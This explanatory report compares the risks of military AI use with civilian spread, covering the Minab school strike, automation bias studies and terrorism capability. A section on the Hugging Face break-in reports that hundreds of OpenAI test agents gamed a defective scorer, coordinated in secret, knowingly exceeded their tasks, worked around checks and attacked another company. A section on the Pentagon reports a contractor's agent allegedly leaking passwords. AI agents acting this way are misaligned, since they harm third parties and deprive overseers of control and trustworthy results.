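# The risks of military use and civilian spread of advanced AI compared

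## Two ways advanced AI spreads, and how their risks can be compared

This report compares the risks of advanced artificial intelligence in the hands of armed forces with the risks of its use by everyone else. The technology is mostly general-purpose. Systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write, program, analyse documents and work through long tasks with little supervision. More specialised software steers drones or picks out targets. Armies, companies, hobbyists and criminals have adopted both kinds.

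Diplomats have mostly discussed the military use and the civilian spread of advanced AI in separate talks. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes this split. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, have stuck closely to military systems. The negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact treated military AI as outside their scope. As a result, there is plenty of argument about each subject but little that compares them.

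### Routes and risks

State military use means a government's armed forces or their contractors using AI, for anything from intelligence analysis to weapons. For example, an analyst on a classified network might ask a chatbot to summarise field reports. Civilian diffusion is the spread of AI capability to companies, individuals and non-state groups. It includes a student or a militia running a downloaded model on a gaming computer.

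Civilians gain access to advanced AI capabilities through paid services, theft, falling training costs and open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot watch for suspicious requests or close accounts, as it could if it sold access over the internet, and it cannot recall the copies or stop users from training the safeguards out. IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. Publishing the weights also lets researchers study the models and gives small firms tools they could not otherwise afford.

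The comparison covers three kinds of harm, which are accidents, misuse and escalation. An accident is harm that nobody responsible for the system intended, as when a self-driving car crashes and kills its passengers. Misuse is harm that the user intends or knowingly accepts in breach of the law. Boulanin and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which criminals used Claude to choose which data to steal, set the ransoms and write the threatening notes. Escalation is an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict, whether or not either side wanted it. They illustrate it with a hypothetical cyber incident that paralyses much of a country's economy. After years of AI-generated falsehoods, the public no longer trusts official information, and the government struggles to contain calls to strike back at whichever state people blame.

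Boulanin and colleagues define misuse differently, as use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. That definition works well enough for civilian products but badly for comparing the two routes. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, opposes any military use of its products, so by that definition a Ukrainian soldier who flies one against an invading column is misusing it. An army that uses a purpose-built targeting system as its vendor intended is not misusing it, even if the attack is unlawful. For this comparison, whether a use is lawful is a better test of misuse than whether the maker approves of it.

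### The same models on both sides

The drones also show how much the two routes overlap. The overlap is even greater with general-purpose models, because armed forces buy much the same products as everyone else. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an October 2026 policy analysis, that four AI companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the US Defense Department in July 2025. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems.

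Anthropic was not one of the eight. It had asked for contract exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused and began replacing Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said the replacement was about 90 percent done by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then, personnel working in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, had moved to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael reported that they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either.

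The military versions sometimes differ from the public ones. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* describes Claude Gov, a variant that Anthropic tuned for national-security work and gave fewer guardrails than the regular model. The military versions are not always better. One US official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems took 20 minutes there. On the government systems, the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

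A gap like that tempts people to bring civilian tools into military workplaces. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes an October 2026 investigation by WIRED. According to WIRED, a contractor's personal coding agent ran for about two months inside an unclassified Pentagon network and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If WIRED's account is right, the accident is hard to classify as either military use or civilian spread.

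In the most extreme form of civilian spread, people run AI models on their own hardware and don't depend on a supplier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It adds that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

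### An argument about misplaced attention

If soldiers and civilians use the same models, rules for commercial AI are also partly arms control. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers have aimed these rules at the wrong danger. Debate had focused on whether a chatbot might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That concern led to reporting requirements for models trained with more than a set amount of computation (10²⁶ operations in the US executive order then in force, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) and to proposals to restrict the publication of weights. Neither measure addresses the use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which the paper argues already puts lives at risk.

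They argue that commercial AI can spread military capability through personal data. AI companies train on material that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers, and much of it records what ordinary people do, where they go and whom they know. These records help to single people out, which makes them useful to both advertisers and military targeting teams. A model retains some of its training data, and attackers can extract part of that by querying the model, without access to its weights. A hostile army could therefore gain surveillance ability from a product that its maker never thought of as a weapon. As a precedent, they cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, the systems Israel used in Gaza. They say these systems' fallible predictions from personal data contributed to a heavy civilian death toll, though they grant that none of the three is a general-purpose model. Their drastic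 remedy is to remove personal data from training sets and perhaps to keep military systems separate from commercial models altogether.

When they wrote in October 2024, much of their evidence that general-purpose models were starting to be used for targeting came from proposals and sales pitches, including a suggestion that images generated by DALL-E could help Pentagon computers interpret a battlefield. ChatGPT and Grok are now inside Maven, so that part of the argument has held up. Their other claim, that fear of biological and nuclear weapons is a distraction because the danger is hypothetical, is weaker. A harm that has never happened can still deserve most of the attention if it would be large enough. Evidence that surveillance and targeting do damage now is a reason to count that damage, but it doesn't show whether it is greater than the harm those weapons could do.

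### Who thinks what

The plainest case for trusting armed forces comes from the Pentagon. CBS News, in *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, quoted Michael as saying "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" at the height of the contract dispute in February 2026. He argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already ruled out the uses Anthropic feared, and that a private company should not write the military's rules. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that he made the same case that month and added that the department's regulations on autonomy, which took years to develop, covered questions such as how to stop a drone swarm that approaches a base faster than people can react. Michael was defending a contract, not comparing soldiers with civilians, but his reasoning also applies to that comparison. Soldiers train, obey orders, work under rules of engagement that limit their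 use of force, and can be punished for breaking them, while a ransomware gang has no equivalent constraints.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Michael without directly contradicting him. Michael's argument is chiefly about misuse, while Amodei objects to autonomous weapons chiefly because of accidents, which can happen even in an army that follows the law. In a statement reported by CBS News, he praised the critical judgement of "our highly trained, professional troops" and denied that an autonomous weapon can match it, because frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are not reliable enough.

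Other critics think military use is plainly the worse of the two. The magazine Current Affairs, in *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, calls building weapons the scariest application of all and complains that AI ethics conferences leave it out. This view rests mainly on two facts. Armed forces own the deadliest weapons, so a bad output or a bad order can quickly kill someone. They also classify what they do, so outsiders learn of errors late or never.

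People whose main fear is an AI system that escapes human control often argue that it matters little whether the system is military or civilian, because a civilian system may come to do whatever a military one can. If a military robot can hold a gun, a civilian robot can pick one up, and a system able to plan its own use of a warship would be alarming wherever it ran. On this view, armies also have good reason to want obedient machines, since they have no use for a weapon that interprets its orders too freely. The objection is that a military system already has weapons, while a civilian one has to acquire them, and every extra step gives people a chance to notice. The strength of this objection depends on how capable the system is. A few extra steps would give little protection against a system that could outwit its keepers at each one, but the lack of missiles greatly limits the harm that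 could come from a model that misreads an image or a criminal with a chatbot.

Others argue that falling costs will spread dangerous capability whatever governments choose. They often cite cryptography, which governments controlled as a strategic technology until cheap computing put it everywhere. Data on open-weight models give this view some support. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. If that continues, a government that restricts a closed model will only briefly delay the spread of its capabilities.

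The value of the delay depends on whether lack of knowledge is what stops people from doing great harm. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think it has rarely been the only obstacle, because would-be mass killers also need materials, money, organisation and the will to act, and groups that depend on a local population's support risk losing it by killing indiscriminately. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo makes this less reassuring. The cult had the money and the will, and its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed largely because its members did not understand the organisms they were growing.

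### Putting both on one scale

These positions talk past one another partly because each attends to a different quantity. Kempkey and colleagues, writing about catastrophic terrorism, break expected harm into three factors, a decomposition that they describe as standard in risk assessment. It extends to any actor who might do deliberate harm, in uniform or out of it, and for a whole route one adds up the actors:

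**expected harm = Σ (attempt rate × success rate × severity)**

The attempt rate is how often an actor tries to do the harm in a given period. The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is how much harm a successful attempt causes. Michael's appeal to law and discipline implies that soldiers have a low attempt rate for unlawful harm. The complaint about arsenals concerns severity. Falling costs add actors to the sum and may raise the success rate of those already in it.

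The risk has to be calculated for each actor separately and then added up. Multiplying the average willingness, skill and means of all users of open-weight models, for example, gives the right answer only if the three are unrelated, and they probably are not. Using averages overstates the danger if the people most willing to do harm tend to be the least skilled, but greatly understates it if a few actors combine will, skill and means, since those few may account for nearly all of the total.

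AI can change each factor separately. Boulanin and colleagues consider its dual-use potential distinctive because AI lowers the skill that an attack requires, lets attackers work at a larger scale, and may open new ways to inflict harm, as when researchers showed that a generative system could design new toxic molecules. Lower skill requirements raise attempts and successes, while novel weapons raise severity. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the attempt and success rates of terrorist attacks, but they are less sure about severity because physical obstacles remain. They caution that they estimate only the direction of each change, not its size.

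The risk of accidents can be estimated by multiplying hours of use, failure rate and severity, since counting attempts only makes sense for deliberate harm. Civilian use involves far more hours than military use, but most of its failures are trivial, such as a wrong date in an essay or a nonsensical summary. A targeting tool is used for fewer hours by fewer people, but one failure can kill a family. The failure rate also depends on the task, and the same model may be dependable on office correspondence and poor at telling a truck from a rocket launcher in a blurred image. It should include only the failures missed by whoever is supposed to check the output. A failure rate measured in civilian use is therefore a poor guide to the rate in military use, and vice versa.

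Escalation is harder to fit into this comparison because the harm depends on what the other side does next. The simplest approach is to count the chance that an incident sets off something larger as part of its severity. Kempkey and colleagues split that chance into steps for a small war that grows into one between great powers. The small war has to start, the powers have to back opposite sides, pressure has to build, and efforts to calm things have to fail. AI might affect any of these steps, including the last, where it could help those efforts as well as hinder them.

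These comparisons should use uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than with the best means available without it. To find it, one calculates each actor's product in the formula with AI and without, then subtracts the second from the first. Using total harm would attribute to AI the destruction that armies could already cause, making the military route look worse merely because armies have always been destructive. Air forces, for example, could flatten cities long before language models existed. Measuring uplift can reverse the ranking of actors by risk. A state with thousands of trained hackers may gain little from a model that turns novices into competent intruders, while a novice gains a great deal. Uplift could even be negative for some armies, if better target recognition means fewer dead civilians.

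The baseline needs the same care when the question is about one model rather than AI in general. When the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven, its staff got ChatGPT and Grok instead of going back to working by hand. Likewise, one more open-weight release adds little danger if people can already download a model that is just as good.

Even if every factor were known, two people could rank the routes differently because one compares average harm, weighting each outcome by its probability, and the other compares worst cases. A route that produces a steady stream of frauds, break-ins and small attacks can have a higher average than one that does modest harm in nearly every year but carries a slight chance of war between nuclear powers. Someone who cares most about outcomes from which there is no recovery will worry more about the second route. Past records can't resolve the disagreement, because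 they may not include the rare disaster, and its probability is the most uncertain number in the comparison. Small groups, as well as states, could cause such a disaster if they were one day able to release an engineered pathogen.

Research on AI and war has concentrated on great-power conflict for this reason, as Kempkey and colleagues observe. They think it has neglected smaller wars, where states arm proxies and fighters learn from one another. Countries in conflict account for about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98 percent of deaths from terrorism, according to Global Terrorism Index figures they cite. Much of the worst non-state violence therefore happens where armies are already fighting, and where a technique or weapon one side uses may soon reach the other.

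## Accidents in military and civilian use

If military training and discipline make dangerous technology safer, armed forces should have fewer accidents with AI than civilians, at least per hour of use. Researchers who study industrial disasters have debated a similar question since the 1980s, and their two main theories lead to opposite answers.

### Two theories

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see at the time. He called it tightly coupled if it has so little slack in time or staff that a fault in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. He argued that a system with both properties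 will eventually have a serious accident, however good its people are, because small faults that are harmless alone will at some point combine. Extra safety devices help less than expected, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Such systems are also hard to run, because operators need freedom to improvise when faults combine in a new way, but tight coupling requires them to follow central orders at once.

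High-reliability theory came from a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations that did dangerous work all day with very few disasters, among them US Navy aircraft carriers and civilian air traffic control. They argued that the leaders of these organisations prevented disasters by putting safety first and funding it, duplicating people and equipment, training constantly and learning from small mistakes. They also let junior staff stop an operation. On a carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck can halt landings. Much of this resembles a good military unit, but civilian air traffic controllers work this way too.

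The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of near misses in the archives, even though nuclear forces should have been the best case for high-reliability theory. They had money, discipline and strong reason to be careful, and no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for takeoff instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

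Some safety measures created dangers of their own. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 a bomber on that duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. One crew member died, and the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the silence for the start of an attack. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted the evidence better. He also thought military discipline could reduce safety as well as improve it, because people who expect punishment for a mistake have a reason not to report it.

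A defender of high-reliability theory can answer that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war, as the theory predicts. The two camps disagree partly about whether a near miss is a failure or a success, but on either theory, slack and independent checks make an accident less likely. The worst military accident yet linked to AI happened after the Pentagon had cut both.

### The strike on the school at Minab

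On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation.

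The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. According to ProPublica, maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The main US military intelligence database, which informs targeting, still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database, so almost seven years later the correction had still not reached the people who needed it.

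In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had to settle their target lists quickly. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and lets staff plan strikes in one program. It can suggest targets and help rank them (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*), and it uses language models to summarise documents. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes. The Minab site was entered with its old label and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

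Some staff expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence on a target was outdated or inconsistent. The investigators could not establish why. Maven gave no such warning about Minab, and the later stages of review, which normally involve imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, did not catch the mistake either.

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might have caught the mistake. The Pentagon built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, and at their height they had about 200 people. ProPublica reports that before a campaign, they would map where civilians lived and moved, and check the list of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the teams by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although it refilled a handful of the posts to help with the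 Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which the Los Angeles Times attributes both to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and the officials were unsure whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

The programme had problems before the cuts. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined a plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. But 15 of its components had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for what until December 2024. Two senior officials then proposed major changes. Hegseth announced no decision on them, yet the department stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, stopped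 holding steering meetings and lost or reassigned many of the staff. The Inspector General warned that the department might be breaking a policy that federal law requires it to have. The Intercept (2026) reported that the central office for this work shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

The Minab case closely fits Perrow's description of a tightly coupled system. Outdated records are common and usually harmless, because somebody has time to recheck them. Here the order to strike quickly took away that time, Maven made it possible to follow the order, and the cuts had removed some of the people who would have done the rechecking. High-reliability theory would also predict such a failure in an organisation that cuts its duplicate checks, so the case does little to settle which theory is right. It does count against the idea that armed forces are inherently reliable, since the same institution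 had the checks one year and had lost most of them by the next.

The strike still counts as an accident if nobody who approved it knew the building was a school, and no published evidence shows that anyone did. But UN investigators wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

### What the software did and what people did

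The investigators attribute most of the causes to people, who failed to update the record, put the 2019 note where targeting staff would not see it, set the pace of the assault, cut the reviewers and left those who remained out of the planning. The officials' complaint about AI is that some Central Command staff relied on it too much. There is no suggestion that an algorithm mistook a playground for a barracks in an image. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says humans make the final decision on what to strike.

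A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. The staff had therefore expected a feasible feature that Maven did not yet have.

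Albergotti goes further than Palantir and argues that more AI would probably have prevented the strike. The school appeared in public sources, including Iranian business listings, and software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the new walls. Reviewers could have asked for that comparison, but they would normally do so only if something already seemed odd. The argument is good on what AI could do but less convincing as a defence of how the military used it in February, when the software sped up planning but did not make anyone's check of the data more thorough. Albergotti was also writing in March, before officials described the staff's mistaken faith in Maven.

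American forces made errors like this before Maven. In 2015 a gunship fired for over an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, after a series of human and equipment errors led its crew to mistake the building for a Taliban target. AI's uplift is therefore what matters, and it depends on how many targets an army strikes as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff without AI strikes 100 targets a day and gets one in 200 badly wrong. With AI it strikes 1,000 a day and gets one in 500 badly wrong. Its error rate has fallen by more than half, but it now hits two wrong sites a day instead of one every two days. The total number of errors falls if the army only finishes a fixed list sooner, but it can rise if the army lengthens the list because it can strike faster.

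Maven has greatly reduced the staff needed to produce targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites figures from a US Army exercise programme before the war, in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Software can presumably do some of those people's jobs better, but any of them might also have noticed a mistake.

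### Trusting the machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, contributed to the deaths of three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The Patriot's software, which tracks objects and helps its crew decide whether they are hostile, misidentified the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in the automated aid, which the crews didn't catch because their organisation habitually relied on the automated settings. The crews were trained soldiers in a disciplined force, but their training encouraged them to defer to the system.

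To find out who is prone to this, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. After most answers, they got a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

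Overall, participants switched their answers 23 percent of the time. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. That suggests a little knowledge is worse than none, but switching is only an indirect sign of bias, since the advice was often correct. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to accept advice from any source.

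Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. The results are the most direct evidence available that soldiers handle AI advice better than civilians. On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for civilians. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the civilians mostly ignored.

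Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit West Point's training, but there are other possible explanations. The civilians answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was part of ordinary life, and the cadets answered three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. None of them was tired, frightened or under a commander who wanted a thousand targets by the next day. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials used for that figure is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people had no need to switch because their first answer was right.

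A more serious limitation for a case like Minab is that the experiment measured only one of the two ways people over-trust a machine. People can act on bad advice, which the cadets mostly avoided doing. They can also fail to act because no alarm has sounded, an error the design gave participants no chance to make. The staff who assumed that Maven would flag old data made this second error.

Too little trust in an automated system can be as deadly as too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that in 1988 shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

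### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main civilian case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of models that work through a task on their own, and intended to keep each one isolated. Defects in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Over several days, hundreds of agents worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway, and in doing so broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

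METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident in detail. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to communicate through shared infrastructure and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, then went ahead. They spent much of their effort getting around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

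This was an accident because nobody responsible for the agents intended the harm. OpenAI had told the agents to attack test software, but they attacked another company. A person who did the same would be guilty of misuse, but the agents were not people who could be held responsible. The accident also differed from Minab, where Maven processed a bad record as its users had asked, because no one had asked OpenAI's agents to do what they did.

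The rest of the incident fits Perrow's account of accidents. Defective tasks, shared infrastructure and an automated scorer were each a minor problem, but together they produced something that nobody at OpenAI had planned for, and it grew quickly. More than 50 agents found the message board within hours of the first message on 8 July, and the attack was under way by 11 July. It wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. METR does not know why so many ended at once.

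The investigation has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes every important redaction. The investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

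The break-in killed nobody, so it was far less severe than Minab. It is also not typical of civilian spread, because a hobbyist with a gaming computer can't run tens of thousands of agents, and the models included an unreleased one that OpenAI called highly persistent. But if open-weight models stay only a few months behind closed ones, many organisations will soon be able to run large groups of agents like these, and most will have fewer security staff than OpenAI.

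### What flying shows about accident rates

Two cases are too few to establish an accident rate. Nobody has published how many targets staff have run through Maven or how many of them were wrong, and there is no count of the hours civilians have spent running AI agents. Aviation has much better records. Soldiers and civilians have both flown for over a century, and US authorities report accidents per 100,000 flight hours for both.

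The US Army Combat Readiness Center recorded 15 Class A flight mishaps, the most serious kind, in fiscal year 2024. A mishap is Class A if it kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys the aircraft, or causes at least $2.5 million in damage. The rate was 1.90 per 100,000 flight hours, which implies about 790,000 hours of flying. It was the worst year since 2007, and the rate had been below one in several of the years before.

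US airlines fly roughly 18 to 20 million hours a year. At the Army's 2024 rate of 1.90 severe accidents per 100,000 hours, they would have about 340 to 380 severe accidents annually. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil accidents, usually counts only a few dozen airline accidents of any kind in a year, many of them injuries from turbulence. In most years no more than two are fatal.

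General aviation, which covers private flying, flight training and most other flying outside the airlines, has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, according to the board's figures. That is around 100 times the airlines' rate of one or two in nearly 20 million hours. The Army's rate would have been about twice that of general aviation if every one of its 15 mishaps had killed someone. Many Class A mishaps kill no one, so the real gap is smaller and in a good year may not exist. The difference between the two civilian groups is therefore far larger than any difference between the Army and general aviation.

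These figures don't show that Army pilots are careless, because they fly helicopters low, at night and in formation, and land them in places with no runway, while airliners spend most of their hours cruising between large airports under radar control. Counting accidents by the hour also favours long flights, because accidents cluster around take-off and landing. The figures do suggest that flying is safest when professional crews do a predictable task under strict outside regulation, none of which requires a military chain of command. Neither military nor civilian use of AI has anything like this combination yet.

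Mishap rates also leave out strikes on the wrong target, which are the accidents that matter most in a comparison of military and civilian AI. They count aircraft crashes, excluding losses to enemy fire. The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew as designed to the coordinates they had been given, so an armed force could carry out such a strike and still have a perfect flight-safety record.

### Whether the wider process keeps the risk low

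Lewis (2018) makes the best-developed argument that armed forces can contain such accidents, in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Lewis examined common fears about military AI and judged the real risk from them to be low. He argued that critics consider the machine in isolation, whereas an armed force uses it within a larger process that includes law, doctrine, training, rules of engagement and a commander's guidance. If a system can tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner but can't tell an insurgent from a farmer with a rifle, the force should certify it for the first job and not use it for the second.

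Minab supports part of Lewis's argument. The fatal error was in the records and the review, so a study of Maven's algorithms alone would have missed it. Lewis had also rightly warned that militaries tend to focus on a new capability and neglect what they need to use it safely, and that relying on opaque software for targeting without independent verification may be unlawful.

The reassuring part has held up less well because it treats the process around the machine as fixed, when a machine can change that process. Once a few people could prepare a target list in minutes, commanders could plan an assault on a scale and schedule that left less time for review. Political leaders can also change the process for reasons unrelated to AI. The laws of war and existing targeting rules were in force on 28 February, and critics of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that these already protected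 civilians and that more oversight might make commanders hesitate.

Lewis also assumed that the AI would be narrow, meaning built for one task. Lewis expected systems that could reason across many tasks to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future, and concluded that no machine could wilfully decide to break the rules. OpenAI's agents planned an attack together while acknowledging that it was outside their instructions. Staff working in Maven now also use general-purpose models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Vincent's report on the Pentagon's move away from Claude. A safety case can no longer assume that such models are unable to break the rules, although they may behave differently in Maven.

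The fixes under way add more software. Palantir's new function re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and The Intercept reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. Both could help, and such software might well have found the analyst's note from 2019. But a second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. If the reviewing software draws on the same database as the targeting software, an outdated entry can cause errors in both, and staff may be less inclined to check for themselves when the two systems agree.

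## Deliberate harm by individuals, criminals and armed groups

Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm and can do it. Individuals, gangs and militias have seldom killed on the scale that armies do. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, gives the usual explanation that extremists have lacked capability more than motive.

Attackers' capability depends on their skill, having enough people to do the work, materials, and practice. Practice matters because experts learn much of what they know by doing a job and making mistakes. AI models can cheaply supply written knowledge and almost any work that a person does at a keyboard. They can't supply explosives or a laboratory, and it is less clear how far their advice can replace practice.

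### What has held attackers back

Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources for its failed biological attacks than most violent groups could gather. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, led the biological work. In 1990 members drove around Tokyo spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin, with no known casualties. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of the cult's building in the city. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists who later tested a sample identified the anthrax as a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals.

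Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. They stressed tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through hands-on work and seldom write down. Endo's team could read the literature but had little experience with these organisms, and it could not safely consult anyone who had more. The cult's chemists were more successful, making the sarin used in the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13 people and injured thousands.

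A model that could help diagnose a failed experiment might have helped Endo more than any recipe. But the cult was too impatient to establish that its material worked before launching attacks, which would have limited the usefulness of a model's advice.

Firearms, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to figures from the Washington think tank CSIS cited in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* accordingly predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* similarly argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. This is a good reason to expect attackers to keep using guns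 and trucks, but they may also use chatbots, which are cheap and adaptable too and can help someone plan an attack with those weapons.

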